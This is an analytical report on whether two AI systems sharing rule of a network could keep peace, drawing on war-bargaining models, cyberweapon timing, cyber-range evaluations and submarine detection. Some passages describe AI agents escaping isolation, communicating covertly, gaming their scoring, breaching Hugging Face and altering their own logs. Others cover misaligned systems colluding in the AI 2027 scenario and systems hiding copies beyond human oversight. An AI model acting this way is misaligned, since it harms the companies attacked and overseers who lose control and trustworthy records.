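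| Attacker's edge | Outcome | Share of income spent on arms | Average value to each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | peace | 2% | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | peace | 4% | 1.06 |
| 1 | peace | 20% | 0.90 |
| 2 | war | 40% | 0.75 |
| 10 | war | 15% | 0.88 |
| 20 | war | 8% | 0.91 |

While peace holds, a larger offensive edge forces both states to spend more on deterring each other. Above an edge of 1, no amount of arms can deter an attack, and they fight. The size of each army matters most when attackers and defenders are evenly matched, and less when the attacker nearly always wins, so the states spend less on a war when the edge is 20 than when it is 2. In an extended version of the model, decisive wars are also shorter. A war takes an average of 11 military operations when the edge is 0.1, 2 when it is 1, and 1.1 when it is 10.

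At an edge of 20, the states' average welfare is 0.91, slightly higher than in the costly peace at an edge of 1. The winner gets 1.36 and the loser gets 0.46, all of it in the first period. Average welfare recovers because the winner has eliminated the other state and no longer pays for defence. Bressler and colleagues give the example of Japan, where warlords fought for over a century until siege cannons and large permanent armies let three of them unify the country. The gains come only after shared rule has ended, so they don't show that shared rule would be safe under strong offense.

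Shared rule is safer when even the winner of a war would lose a lot. In the example, a state certain of victory would still not attack if it would lose more than 0.4 per period by fighting. Bressler and colleagues call this the Pyrrhic victory condition. If each operation causes a loss of 0.3, a war causes an average loss of 0.6 when the edge is 1, so nobody attacks. When the edge is 10, the average loss is 0.33, which is too small to deter a state certain of victory.

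This complicates Goldstein's worry that people and AI systems could not agree on limits to a war, such as sparing cities or keeping within borders, because AI systems may have no cities or territory of their own. Two similar AI systems might find such limits more easily, for example by leaving each other's backups alone. The limits would greatly reduce the damage if war came, but they would also give each side less reason to avoid starting one. If they reduced each side's losses from 0.15 to 0.08, even the modest first-strike advantage would leave no stable share.

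### Whether a risk-neutral AI would be cautious

Fearon's argument that riskier wars can favour peace assumes that the parties dislike risk. A risk-neutral AI system, which cares only about its average share, would not, and in a crisis it would attack at a much lower perceived threat. Suppose an attacker wins 60 per cent of the time, the winner keeps 80 per cent of the stake and the loser keeps nothing. A risk-neutral party with half of the stake attacks once it sees a 20 per cent chance that its partner will attack. A party with Fearon's square-root preferences, which make it risk-averse, waits until that chance reaches 66 per cent.

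It is less clear how much protection this caution has given in practice. Van Evera accepts Fearon's logic but finds very few policymakers who treated offense dominance as a reason for caution. If human leaders seldom reasoned that way, a risk-neutral AI would be at less of a disadvantage compared with them. An AI system might also be cautious without special training if a modest share would get it most of what it wanted and it would lose everything by being eliminated.

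A risk-neutral system can also accept a bargain, because a certain half of the stake is worth more than an even chance of 80 per cent of it, which averages 40 per cent. But arrangements for such a system have to lower its average gain from striking first.

### Inspection and dispersal

A peaceful division is possible when the combined cost of war exceeds the first-strike advantage, so one way to protect shared rule is to reduce that advantage. If A and B can inspect each other's systems, each may notice preparations for an attack in time to respond. If this warning lowers an attacker's chance of winning from 60 to 55 per cent, and war costs each side 0.15, the range of stable shares doubles in width, from 0.45–0.55 to 0.40–0.60. Parties are also more likely to fight when they disagree about who would win, which is why Goldstein recommends better measurement of AI capabilities.

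Inspection can also show an inspector where its partner is weak. If it raised an attacker's chance of success from 60 to 70 per cent instead, the first-strike advantage would rise to 0.4 and no share would be stable. Whether inspection helps therefore depends on what the inspector sees. Evidence that a partner is building a weapon mainly helps the inspector defend itself, while a map of the partner's security software is mainly useful for attack. Two AI systems might use a sealed program that examined each of them and reported only whether it had found preparations for an attack. They would still have to trust the program, and a system that could corrupt it could hide its own preparations and learn its partner's weaknesses.

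Van Evera argues that states need verification most when offense dominates, because small violations then matter more, but that verification is also hardest then, because states become more secretive. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. The rivals would need to verify that the AI systems they knew about could not or would not help with such an attack, and that no other highly capable systems existed. Ruling out secret data centres could require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country.

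Spreading assets out so that no single attack can reach them all also reduces the first-strike advantage, but it makes them harder to inspect, so it is harder to prove that nothing is hidden. If B keeps machines that A cannot find, A has less reason to attack by surprise but more reason to fear that B is preparing something. The two measures conflict less if each side knows how much the other holds but not how to disable all of it at once.

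### What a second strike could mean for an AI system

Dispersal deters an attack mainly by increasing what the attacker would have to use up or lose. An AI system can strike back only if part of it survives the attack, can still act and can harm something the attacker values. The harm need not be physical. The system might withhold knowledge the attacker needs to run the shared economy, or persuade people and companies to stop working with the attacker. Refusing to cooperate may achieve little against an attacker that cares only about the machines it has already taken.

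Such an ability has a serious drawback, because copies or resources that a partner cannot reach may also be out of reach of the people who are supposed to oversee the system. Two AI systems that feared only each other would have reason to become harder to shut down, and from the outside this could look the same as preparing to resist human control. A deterrent that people hold on behalf of both systems would avoid much of this danger, but the systems would then no longer rule entirely without a third party.

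### Deposits and damage triggers

Patell and Guest propose a deposit of this kind for the United States, after finding that simpler assurances would be weak. Rivals would learn little from a sacrifice made in advance, because a government that planned to dominate them would have even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive attack, and so would make the same sacrifice. A public promise works only if the government would lose more by breaking it than it would gain from domination. Even then, the country may stop caring about its reputation once it is powerful enough, or its aims may change as domination becomes possible. Changing aims could be a worse problem for AI systems, because a developer, or the system itself, can alter the system's goals through further training.

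A deposit secures a bargain with something that can be taken away, instead of with reputation. The United States might place a large number of AI chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. A deposit that had to be returned by a set date would leave the United States free to attack after that date. But because the United States could use these chips while they were abroad, it would not need such a date.

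For co-rulers, the difficulty is the size of the deposit. Suppose A holds half of the stake and, without a deposit, expects 0.75 from striking first. The deposit must remove the extra 0.25. If the host is sure to destroy the deposit when A wins, 0.28 is enough. If A has a one-in-three chance of recovering it by force, it must be at least 0.42, which is most of what A owns. Patell and Guest also point out that AI could make a country so rich that a deposit that is large today becomes trivial. The deposit would then have to grow with the economy.

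Another approach is to make the stake useless to anyone who seizes it. Suppose a party's machines become permanently unusable if its partner takes them over. Even with the large first-strike advantage and a cost of war of 0.15, A would then expect only 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.30 from attacking, well below the 0.5 it has in peace. Fear would lead A to strike only if it put the chance of being attacked above 50 per cent. This arrangement works well against greed, but it would do much less to deter a system that wanted its partner gone because it thought the partner would ruin the stake.

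An attacker would also try to disable the mechanism first. In this example, attacking is worthwhile once A thinks it has better than a 44 per cent chance of disabling it. False alarms are another danger, since a trigger that fires by mistake once a century on average has about a 40 per cent chance of a false alarm within 50 years. Patell and Guest make a related proposal for automatic degradation, in which a first strike triggers the loss of the attacker's own key assets. They suggest that the mechanism could lock assets for a time instead of destroying them, which would make mistakes less harmful but also reduce the penalty.

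### Making an attack require the partner's consent

Co-rulers could also prevent either party from using the means of attack alone. If the shared machines ran important tasks only when both A and B approved them with their cryptographic keys, A could not use the machines against B, and would lose the use of them for important tasks if it destroyed B. Joint control protects only against attacks that need the shared machines, so each party's private resources would have to be too small for a successful strike.

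A party that can refuse approval can also demand concessions in return for it. If each system has a 2 per cent chance per year of accidentally losing its key, there is about a 4 per cent chance per year that both lose the use of everything that requires the two keys. Giving a third key to someone else and requiring any two of the three reduces this to about 0.1 per cent, but either AI system could then gain full control by winning over the third holder or stealing its key.

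Weapons could have similar restrictions. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", the engineer Eric Drexler's idea for weapons that fire only in response to aggression. Such a weapon would have to detect attacks reliably, even though an owner that wanted to strike first could fake an attack on itself and an enemy could hide a real one. A weapon built to work only inside its owner's territory would just need to detect its location, which is simpler. This restriction would be less useful for AI systems on one network, which may have no border between them.

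The AI systems might instead become unable or unwilling to attack. For the American case, Patell and Guest consider building systems that refuse to help threaten another country's survival, or that lack the skills to do so. Developers cannot yet make systems refuse reliably, and removing dangerous skills might also remove much of a system's value for science. Two co-rulers would face the same difficulties, and each would need proof that the other had made the change.

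### Promises that the partner can read

The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) that cooperation is possible even in a single encounter if the players act through computer programs that can read each other before deciding what to do. Suppose two AI systems submit the same program, which stays at peace if the other program's text is identical to its own and attacks otherwise. Neither program attacks, and neither system can gain by submitting an aggressive program instead, because the other's program would read it and attack too. Fearon's gunslingers could keep the peace in the same way, since each would know before they met whether the other meant to shoot.

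Requiring identical text makes the arrangement fragile, because a single extra space would lead to war. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Mihály Bárász and colleagues replaced the comparison with a search for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate. Their program cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs cooperate even if their code differs, and a program that always defects cannot exploit either of them.

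The results are about short programs whose behaviour follows from their code. Large AI models consist of billions of numbers, and nobody can yet prove from these how a model will act. A would also need to know that B was running the code it showed and would not replace it later. Showing the code raises the objection to inspection again, since A might find flaws to exploit. The research shows that readable and binding commitments could solve the commitment problem, but it does not show how today's AI systems could make them.

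### Adding co-rulers

A third member that comes to the victim's aid can reduce the reward for striking first. Suppose an attacker wins 90 per cent of the time against one partner alone, but 30 per cent of the time if a third member intervenes. If that member intervenes in half of all attacks, the attacker's overall chance of winning falls to 60 per cent. A war in which each side loses 0.15 of the value at stake is then enough of a deterrent to keep the peace, whereas no division would be stable without the third member.

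The protection depends heavily on how fast the third member can act. If it can act before the seizure is complete only one time in ten, the attacker wins 84 per cent of the time and the protection disappears. The third member must also be willing to help. Britain and Russia could have opposed Prussia in 1866 but stood aside, and a third co-ruler may even join the attack, as in the models of three-member rule. Extra co-rulers are more promising if each holds a key to something an attacker needs, because they can then protect the victim by doing nothing. People could hold these keys, which would also preserve some human control.

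### A successor that both sides build

Bressler and colleagues note that joining two states by agreement is better than conquest, because the two can stop paying to defend against each other without fighting a war. They add that such mergers often fail because neither side can rely on promises about how to share power afterwards. AI systems may have an option that states lack, since they could design a new system together and let it replace them both.

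*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, includes such a deal. In one of its two endings, the leading American and Chinese systems have goals that their developers never intended. A war would be risky for both, so they arrange a treaty under which they jointly design a successor called Consensus-1. Its official purpose is to benefit everyone, but they build it to serve a compromise between their own goals. Workers gradually replace the computer chips in both countries with tamper-evident ones that run only the new system, and neither side gains enough of an advantage at any stage to threaten the other.

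The gradual exchange is a sensible way to handle shifting power, because replacing a small fraction of the chips at a time would normally keep each shift too small to start a war. But the two systems eventually become too weak to correct any mistake in the successor's design. Each therefore has a reason to hide a preference for itself in the successor, and each must be able to find whatever the other has hidden, which the scenario assumes they can do well enough. The scenario is fiction, so it illustrates how such a deal might go but isn't evidence that one would work.

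The successor must also keep the bargain when it builds its own successor. Patell and Guest consider a rule that each system would help build the next only if the next had the same guarantee. They expect this to be extremely hard and warn that it would suppress people's ability to change an AI system's goals, which many researchers consider necessary for preventing accidents. It could also make badly chosen principles permanent. In the scenario, the deal between the two AI systems holds, but Consensus-1 later kills almost everyone because the compromise protected only the goals of the systems that negotiated it.

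## Could a cyberattack disarm a co-ruler in one blow?

Joint keys, private backups and tamper-evident chips protect an AI system only if its partner cannot break into the machines that hold them. When one state launches a cyberattack on another, it is usually to support some other operation. The attack might slow a nuclear command network while missiles are on their way, but it does not itself harm the victim's soldiers and ministers. An AI system, however, runs on computers, so if A breaks into B's data centres, it may reach B itself, as well as the machines B would fight with and whatever B would use to retaliate. A could shut B down, or alter it so that it kept running but no longer resisted.

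Breaking in also does less damage than bombing, since the attacker wants the machines in working order. The prospect of a less destructive war deters attackers less, so even a modest first-strike advantage could leave no stable way to share the network.

But damage to software is easier to undo. An army that loses its tanks has to build new ones, while an AI system with a clean copy of itself and somewhere to run it might be running again within hours. To disarm B, A therefore has to break into B's systems and prevent B from restoring itself.

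### Counting the flaws that only the attacker knows

An attacker could break in through a zero-day, a software flaw that the program's developers and users don't know about. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask who benefits when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding such flaws. In their model, a flaw is useful to the attacker only if the attacker has found it and the defender has not.

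Suppose B's software has N flaws, of which A finds a and B finds d, each searching at random. The chance that B has missed any particular flaw is (N − d)/N, so the number of usable flaws that A can expect to hold is

a × (N − d)/N.

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, B has missed 90 per cent of them, and A expects 10 × 0.9 = 9 usable flaws. If both double their effort, A expects 20 × 0.8 = 16. The second column of the table continues the calculation. The third shows how many flaws A must find to expect one usable flaw, given what B has found.

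| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws A expects to hold | Flaws A must find to expect one usable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 19 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 75 | 19 | 4 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | impossible |

At first A and B rarely find the same flaws, so A can use nearly everything it finds. Once B has found more than half of the flaws, further searching by both sides mostly leads A to flaws that B has already fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

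If a single flaw is enough for an attack, the defender gains the advantage only late in the search for flaws. When both sides have found 90 of the 100 flaws, A can still expect to know nine that B has missed. Each one takes A more work to find, but a partner as capable as B can do that work.

Garfinkel and Dafoe measure how much each side's effort achieves and set aside first-strike advantage as a separate concept. Their model still suggests when that advantage would be large. If A and B search each other's software equally hard, in the middle rows each finds flaws it can exploit, and whichever attacks first may disable the other before it can respond. In the last row neither can attack this way, so it no longer matters who moves first.

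They find the same pattern in a model of ground invasion. A defender spreads its army evenly across ten points on a border because it doesn't know where the attacker will strike. The attacker concentrates its troops, sending up to one unit to each point it strikes, and loses two units for every unit of defenders it overcomes. If each side has one unit in total, the defender has 0.1 at every point, so the attacker loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. If each has three units, the defender has 0.3 at every point, so the attacker loses 0.6 at each of the three points it strikes and gets 1.2 through in total. If each has five, the defender has 0.5 at every point and no attackers get through.

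In both models, the attacker exploits gaps until the defender can afford to close them all. The Maginot Line, France's chain of border fortifications, did not cover the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the expense, and Germany went around it in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had spent twice as much. They are more doubtful about missile defence, because interceptors would interfere with one another before there were enough of them to close every gap.

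### What the defender needs for the result to hold

The model assumes a fixed number of flaws, but updates keep adding new ones. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) cites research that found more than 400 serious problems in the Firefox browser and more than 800 in Chrome over three years. Suppose updates add ten flaws to B's software each month, and B then finds half of all its unknown flaws. About ten unknown flaws will remain at the end of every month. If B finds 90 per cent instead, about one will remain. B could also update its software less often, but that would be hard if it had to keep improving to match A.

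The model also assumes that the flaws one side finds are unrelated to those the other finds. This seems close to the truth for human researchers. Axelrod and Iliev report that other people independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 per cent of the browser flaws within three years. This low rate suggests that human effort belongs near the top of the table, where more searching helps attackers.

The flaws that two AI systems find might overlap much more. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimised tools may find more of the same flaws than people do, and they show that greater overlap favours the defender. If A and B are copies of one model, each might find 50 flaws, with 90 per cent of them in common. A would then have only five usable flaws instead of 25. A could try to avoid this by searching in ways it expected B not to think of.

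Two systems that run the same software also learn about each other's weaknesses whenever they check their own. A search that A began only to defend itself would also show it ways to attack B, and B could not tell from the search alone whether A meant to defend itself or to attack.

Finally, the defender must fix the flaws it finds. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study in which about 30 per cent of publicly disclosed flaws remained unpatched after a month. If B leaves 30 per cent of the flaws it has found open when A attacks, the number A can use peaks at about 36 and then falls only to 30, even when both sides have found all 100, so most of the defender's late advantage disappears. An AI system could presumably patch faster than a company with thousands of employees, but it would have to be careful, because a bad patch to the software it runs on could disable it.

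### When to use a stored weapon

The holder of a working cyber weapon has to decide when to use it. An attack may reveal the flaw it relies on, but the target may also find that flaw while the attacker waits. Axelrod and Iliev describe the choice with two probabilities. Persistence, P, is the chance that an unused weapon will still work a year from now. Stealth, S, is the chance that a weapon used today will still work a year from now.

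What the attacker could gain varies from year to year. The attacker knows this year's stakes and how likely each level is in future, but not when a high-stakes year will come. Its best policy is to choose a threshold and attack only when the stakes reach it. Let q be the chance that they do so in a given year, G the average gain when they do, and w the weight the attacker gives to next year relative to this one. The value of the weapon, V, is then

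V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV.

The first term covers years when the attacker uses the weapon and may be able to use it again. The second covers years when it holds back and hopes the weapon survives. Solving for V gives

V = qG / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)].

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with stakes set by the roll of a die. They set w at 0.9 and assume that using the weapon halves its chance of surviving the year. If an unused weapon is certain to survive, waiting for a 4 or higher is worth 7.69, while attacking on every roll is worth 6.36. The table gives the best threshold in their example and in a variant where the weapon works only once.

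| Chance that an unused weapon survives the year | Lowest roll worth an attack, if use halves that chance | Lowest roll worth an attack, if the weapon works once |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 5 |
| 80% | 3 | 3 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 |

The sooner a weapon is likely to stop working, the less it takes to justify using it. A disarming strike is closest to the last column, because afterwards the victim will be either gone or on guard.

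For co-rulers, the stakes are constant, because B's half of the network is there every day. Axelrod and Iliev find that when the stakes are constant, the best policy is to attack at once, so a co-ruler that already expects to gain from attacking has no reason to wait. The risk that a cyberweapon will stop working matters more to a co-ruler that prefers peace but keeps the weapon in case its partner turns hostile. A can wait for clear evidence of a threat if its weapon will probably last for years, but might attack on a vague suspicion if the weapon may be useless next month.

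B cannot easily prevent an attack by offering A concessions either, because a secret cyber weapon that can win a war is of little use in a negotiation. If A reveals the flaw to prove its strength, B will fix it. If A says nothing, B has no reason to offer more.

Axelrod and Iliev expect that as people search harder for flaws, weapons will expire sooner and their owners will use them earlier as a result. Combined with Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this suggests that better searching would eventually protect B, but would first give A a set of weapons it was about to lose, and so a reason to use them soon. An attack that relies on several flaws is especially likely to expire. If it needs four, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of lasting the month, the probability that all four last is 66 per cent. If better searching lowers the chance for each flaw to 70 per cent, that probability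 falls to 24 per cent.

Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, used four zero-days. Axelrod and Iliev infer that it had low persistence. It also had high stealth, since it went undetected for 17 months, and the stakes were high. These three factors all favour early use, and Stuxnet was apparently used early.

This is an illustration more than a test, because Axelrod and Iliev estimated the stealth and persistence after they knew the outcome. They conclude from their model that China acted too soon when it cut off rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010 over a detained fishing captain, and that it should have saved that power for a more important dispute. A model of the best choice can still be right when a state chooses differently, but such a case makes it a weaker guide to what anyone will do. *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, by Paulson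 and Griffin, offers a rival model that they say depends on fewer hard-to-measure quantities.

The target in Axelrod and Iliev's model also has no weapon of its own, and they leave the two-sided case to later work. If both co-rulers had cyberweapons, each would know that the other might hold one that would soon stop working, and so would fear a surprise attack more. A quiet period would do little to reassure them. Axelrod and Iliev warn against judging your own vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low, because an attacker may be saving its best weapons.

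### Simulated attacks on company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well current models can carry out cyberattacks by using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, represents a company network that an attacker can take over completely in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

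In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, a newer version finished in six of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. That version was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

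Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement between April and May. A model with a true success rate of 45 per cent could easily succeed three times in one set of ten and six times in another. The first complete takeovers are stronger evidence of improvement, since no earlier model had achieved one.

The network was also an easy target. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that it had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. A model that succeeds 60 per cent of the time has a 94 per cent chance of getting in at least once in three tries, but a co-ruler whose first strike raised the alarm might never get a second try. By Tan's formula, with retaliation that does 100 in damage and an attack that costs 1, a single attempt with a 60 per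 cent chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 68.

AISI has since built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results show their capabilities but not whether the public versions would carry out such an attack.

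Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra. The test network ran automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and one important set of security features was off for technical reasons. Unlike most company networks, the test network was small and had no cloud services or real users, though a network run entirely by AI systems might also have few human users.

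Tests on real products give less one-sided results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the model-evaluation company Irregular, describes tasks that require finding new flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy tasks, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones. Each rate was roughly double GPT-5.6 Sol's or better. Neither model solved any task in the most difficult category.

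Fifteen hours would be a long time for an AI system that monitored its own network continuously, though it is short for a human security team that doesn't work overnight. But much of an attack is preparation, and A could do some of it on a copy of B's software, where B couldn't see it. AISI's run times are therefore a poor guide to how long B would have to react once A reached B's machines.

### Seven hundred agents in the Hugging Face breach

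A breach in July 2026 offers evidence from outside a simulation. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit known software flaws, and some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages. They looked for ways to cheat the scoring program, and many of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

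METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. The first message appeared on the evening of 8 July, and more than 50 agents had joined within a few hours. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

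The agents divided the work among themselves. One handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Although the agents had separate tasks and nobody had asked them to cooperate, some ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks in order to learn something useful to the group. This is a reason to expect little free-riding inside an AI co-ruler made up of many copies. In Hausken's model, members who free-ride by leaving the fighting to others help keep the peace between groups.

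Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that agents had been leaving notes for one another since May through a service OpenAI provided for installing software. OpenAI took the compromised service offline and rebuilt it in early July, but within days agents were using the new version to communicate by another method.

The agents also worked on altering the records of their actions. METR found small alterations in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Two co-rulers who relied on each other's logs for warning of an attack would have to allow for the possibility that those logs had been altered, although METR saw no agent hide a large operation.

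METR's account also has limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had far too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. Some messages were missing from their data, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that it withheld nothing else important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

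The breach shows that hundreds of agents can organise an attack on a real company in under three days. It is weak evidence about a contest between equals, because Hugging Face was not an AI system of similar ability and had no particular reason to expect an attack from OpenAI's test. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked. They ran code on several of Hugging Face's servers, but the breach doesn't show whether they could have kept control against a determined effort to remove them.

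TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* lists OpenAI's planned responses, which include closer monitoring of the agents' reasoning and a pause in some activity whenever staff cannot quickly explain a security alert. Co-rulers could adopt a similar rule for pausing work on their shared machines. It would give each of them time to investigate, but a hostile partner could also trigger alerts on purpose to halt the shared work.

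### Whether AI favours the attacker

AI models' attack skills have improved faster than AISI expected. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and in May it found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well ahead of even the faster trend. Help Net Security notes that AISI did not know whether this was a single jump or a new rate of progress. AISI's test suite had also become too easy to measure the best models precisely.

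These figures cover only offense, so they don't measure the balance between offense and defense. Defenders can use the same skill to find flaws and fix them. In March 2026, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, described how AI could help defenders search their own systems, sort through alerts and block suspicious activity automatically. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI also suggested that organisations consider using AI for "game-changing improvements in defense", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine.

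Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by letting selected software companies use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws while withholding it from the public. It claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, some of them decades old. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model shows why a head start could work. If defenders find 80 of 100 flaws before an attacker finds 50, the attacker can expect to have ten usable flaws, compared with 25 if defenders had found only 50.

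Defenders may also search for flaws more effectively because they have a program's source code, its human-readable form. The Decoder reports that the security company XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42 per cent fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55 per cent fewer when it could read the source code.

Two equal AI co-rulers would lack two advantages that can help a defender. They would gain new abilities at about the same time, and if they shared software, both could read its source code. They might make up for this by responding to an intrusion within seconds and patching within minutes, which few companies can do.

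After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC's Peter Haigh called the models a significant step up and urged organisations to reconsider their risks. Help Net Security reports that he also warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could go unnoticed by a capable security team. Garfinkel and Dafoe had judged the short-run effect of automated searching for flaws ambiguous. They expected it to favour defense in the long run if defenders could find most flaws faster than new ones appeared.

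The evidence since then supports the view that AI currently gives attackers an advantage over weakly defended networks. No published test described here has included a defender that searches for flaws, patches them and responds to attacks at machine speed, so it remains unclear who would win between two systems that can both do this.

### Separating an outage from a seizure

Even a successful cyberattack may disrupt its target only temporarily. Stuxnet disabled about 1,000 of Iran's 5,000 centrifuges, and Iran seems to have repaired the damage within two months. Axelrod and Iliev estimate that the worm delayed Iran's nuclear programme by about six months. An Iranian attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco spread to 30,000 workstations, but the company finished cleaning up within four days. Its most important systems were on separate networks that the attack did not reach.

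An AI that knocks its co-ruler offline can seize sole power if it uses the outage to make the co-ruler's return impossible. Suppose A knocks B offline for four days. If A needs two days to find B's backups and replace every key that B could use to get back in, B cannot return. If A needs a week, B returns on the fifth day, knowing that A tried to remove it.

AISI's simulations stop too early to distinguish these outcomes. The Last Ones ends when the model takes over the network, and Zero Energy ends when it gains administrative control of the research systems. A test for co-rulers would have to start there and continue for days or weeks. Two equally capable AI systems would each run on half of a simulated network, with backups and some means of damaging the other. One would attack, and the other could respond, restore itself and strike back. The test would measure how much of the original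 network each could still use at the end.

The two systems would take turns attacking first, to estimate the first-strike advantage. Suppose every trial ended with one side holding the whole network, and war left each side worse off by 15 per cent of the network's value. Stable shares would then exist only if the first mover won fewer than 65 per cent of trials. Ten trials would be too few to show whether the win rate was above or below that threshold, but about 400 would reduce the margin of error to roughly five percentage points.

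Researchers should warn the defender that an attack is likely in some trials but not in others, to measure how much alertness protects it. In some trials, the defender should also have backups that the attacker has never been told about. Otherwise, the test would measure only how well the attacker can destroy what it already knows the defender has.

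## Could automated forces and AI-designed weapons prevent retaliation?

Even a successful cyberattack may miss weapons that take no orders over the network and backups stored offline. To be safe from these, A would have to use physical force. It would have to find the forces B could retaliate with, destroy them before B could use them, intercept whatever survived, and end up with a stake that still works.

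Most research on the first three tasks is about nuclear weapons. Two AI systems might control missiles or armed drones, or they might have only computers and the factories that supply them. The research applies to such systems only if B's means of retaliation are physical objects that A has to locate and hit.

A can partly make up for failure at one of the first three tasks by doing better at another. Suppose B has 300 missiles. A finds 90 per cent of them, destroys 95 per cent of those it finds and intercepts 90 per cent of those B then launches. On average, about four get through. Raising the share found to 99 per cent would cut that average to about two, while raising only the share intercepted to 99 per cent would cut it to about 0.4, because interceptors can also stop missiles that A never found. Pimpale therefore thinks missile defence is what makes a disarming strike viable.

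### Finding submarines

In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. The decade to 2040 would then bring as much progress as a century at the old pace. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last of them went on its first patrol, sensing would already be better than it was once expected to be fifty years after that submarine retired.

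A century of research might still not make submarines easy to find. Pruet and colleagues discuss, among other technologies, magnetic sensors made with superconductors that work at higher temperatures. AI shows some promise in the search for such materials, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. But a submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor a thousand times more sensitive has only ten times the range. Pimpale mentions a Chinese detector with a range of 6 kilometres. Covering 30 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 265,000 of these. A thousandfold improvement in sensitivity would reduce that to about 2,700, if the sensors could still distinguish a submarine from natural magnetic noise.

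Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, concludes that of the technologies he examined, only the use of AI to process passive sonar data can improve detection. He expects gradual gains from it and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. An earlier summary of his research, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, argues that quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors don't address what currently limits detection, and that satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond what seems plausible in the foreseeable future.

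Sanchez and the OpenAI paper don't necessarily contradict each other, since decades of ordinary progress could take only a few years if research sped up tenfold. They would disagree about the outcome only if the main obstacle is a lack of knowledge rather than the physics of the sea. Some obstacles are clearly physical. Clouds block the lasers that satellites could use to look for submarines, though an attacker could wait for clear skies, and satellite radar can detect a submarine's wake only in certain conditions. Pimpale, who is much more optimistic about detection, accepts that no single method would be decisive. He thinks a country with a large enough lead in AI could combine several methods, add fleets of underwater drones and field the system in two to four years.

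Faster research would also help submarines hide. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects new technology to do more to protect missile submarines than to threaten them over the next 20 years. Russia and China keep theirs close to home, where aircraft, mines and seabed sensors can threaten any submarine sent to find them. Installing and maintaining these defences is easier than searching a distant ocean. American submarines have tens of millions of square kilometres to hide in, and nuclear submarines are already so quiet that they occasionally collide underwater. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming is also shortening the range at which sonar can detect submarines in most of the areas it studied.

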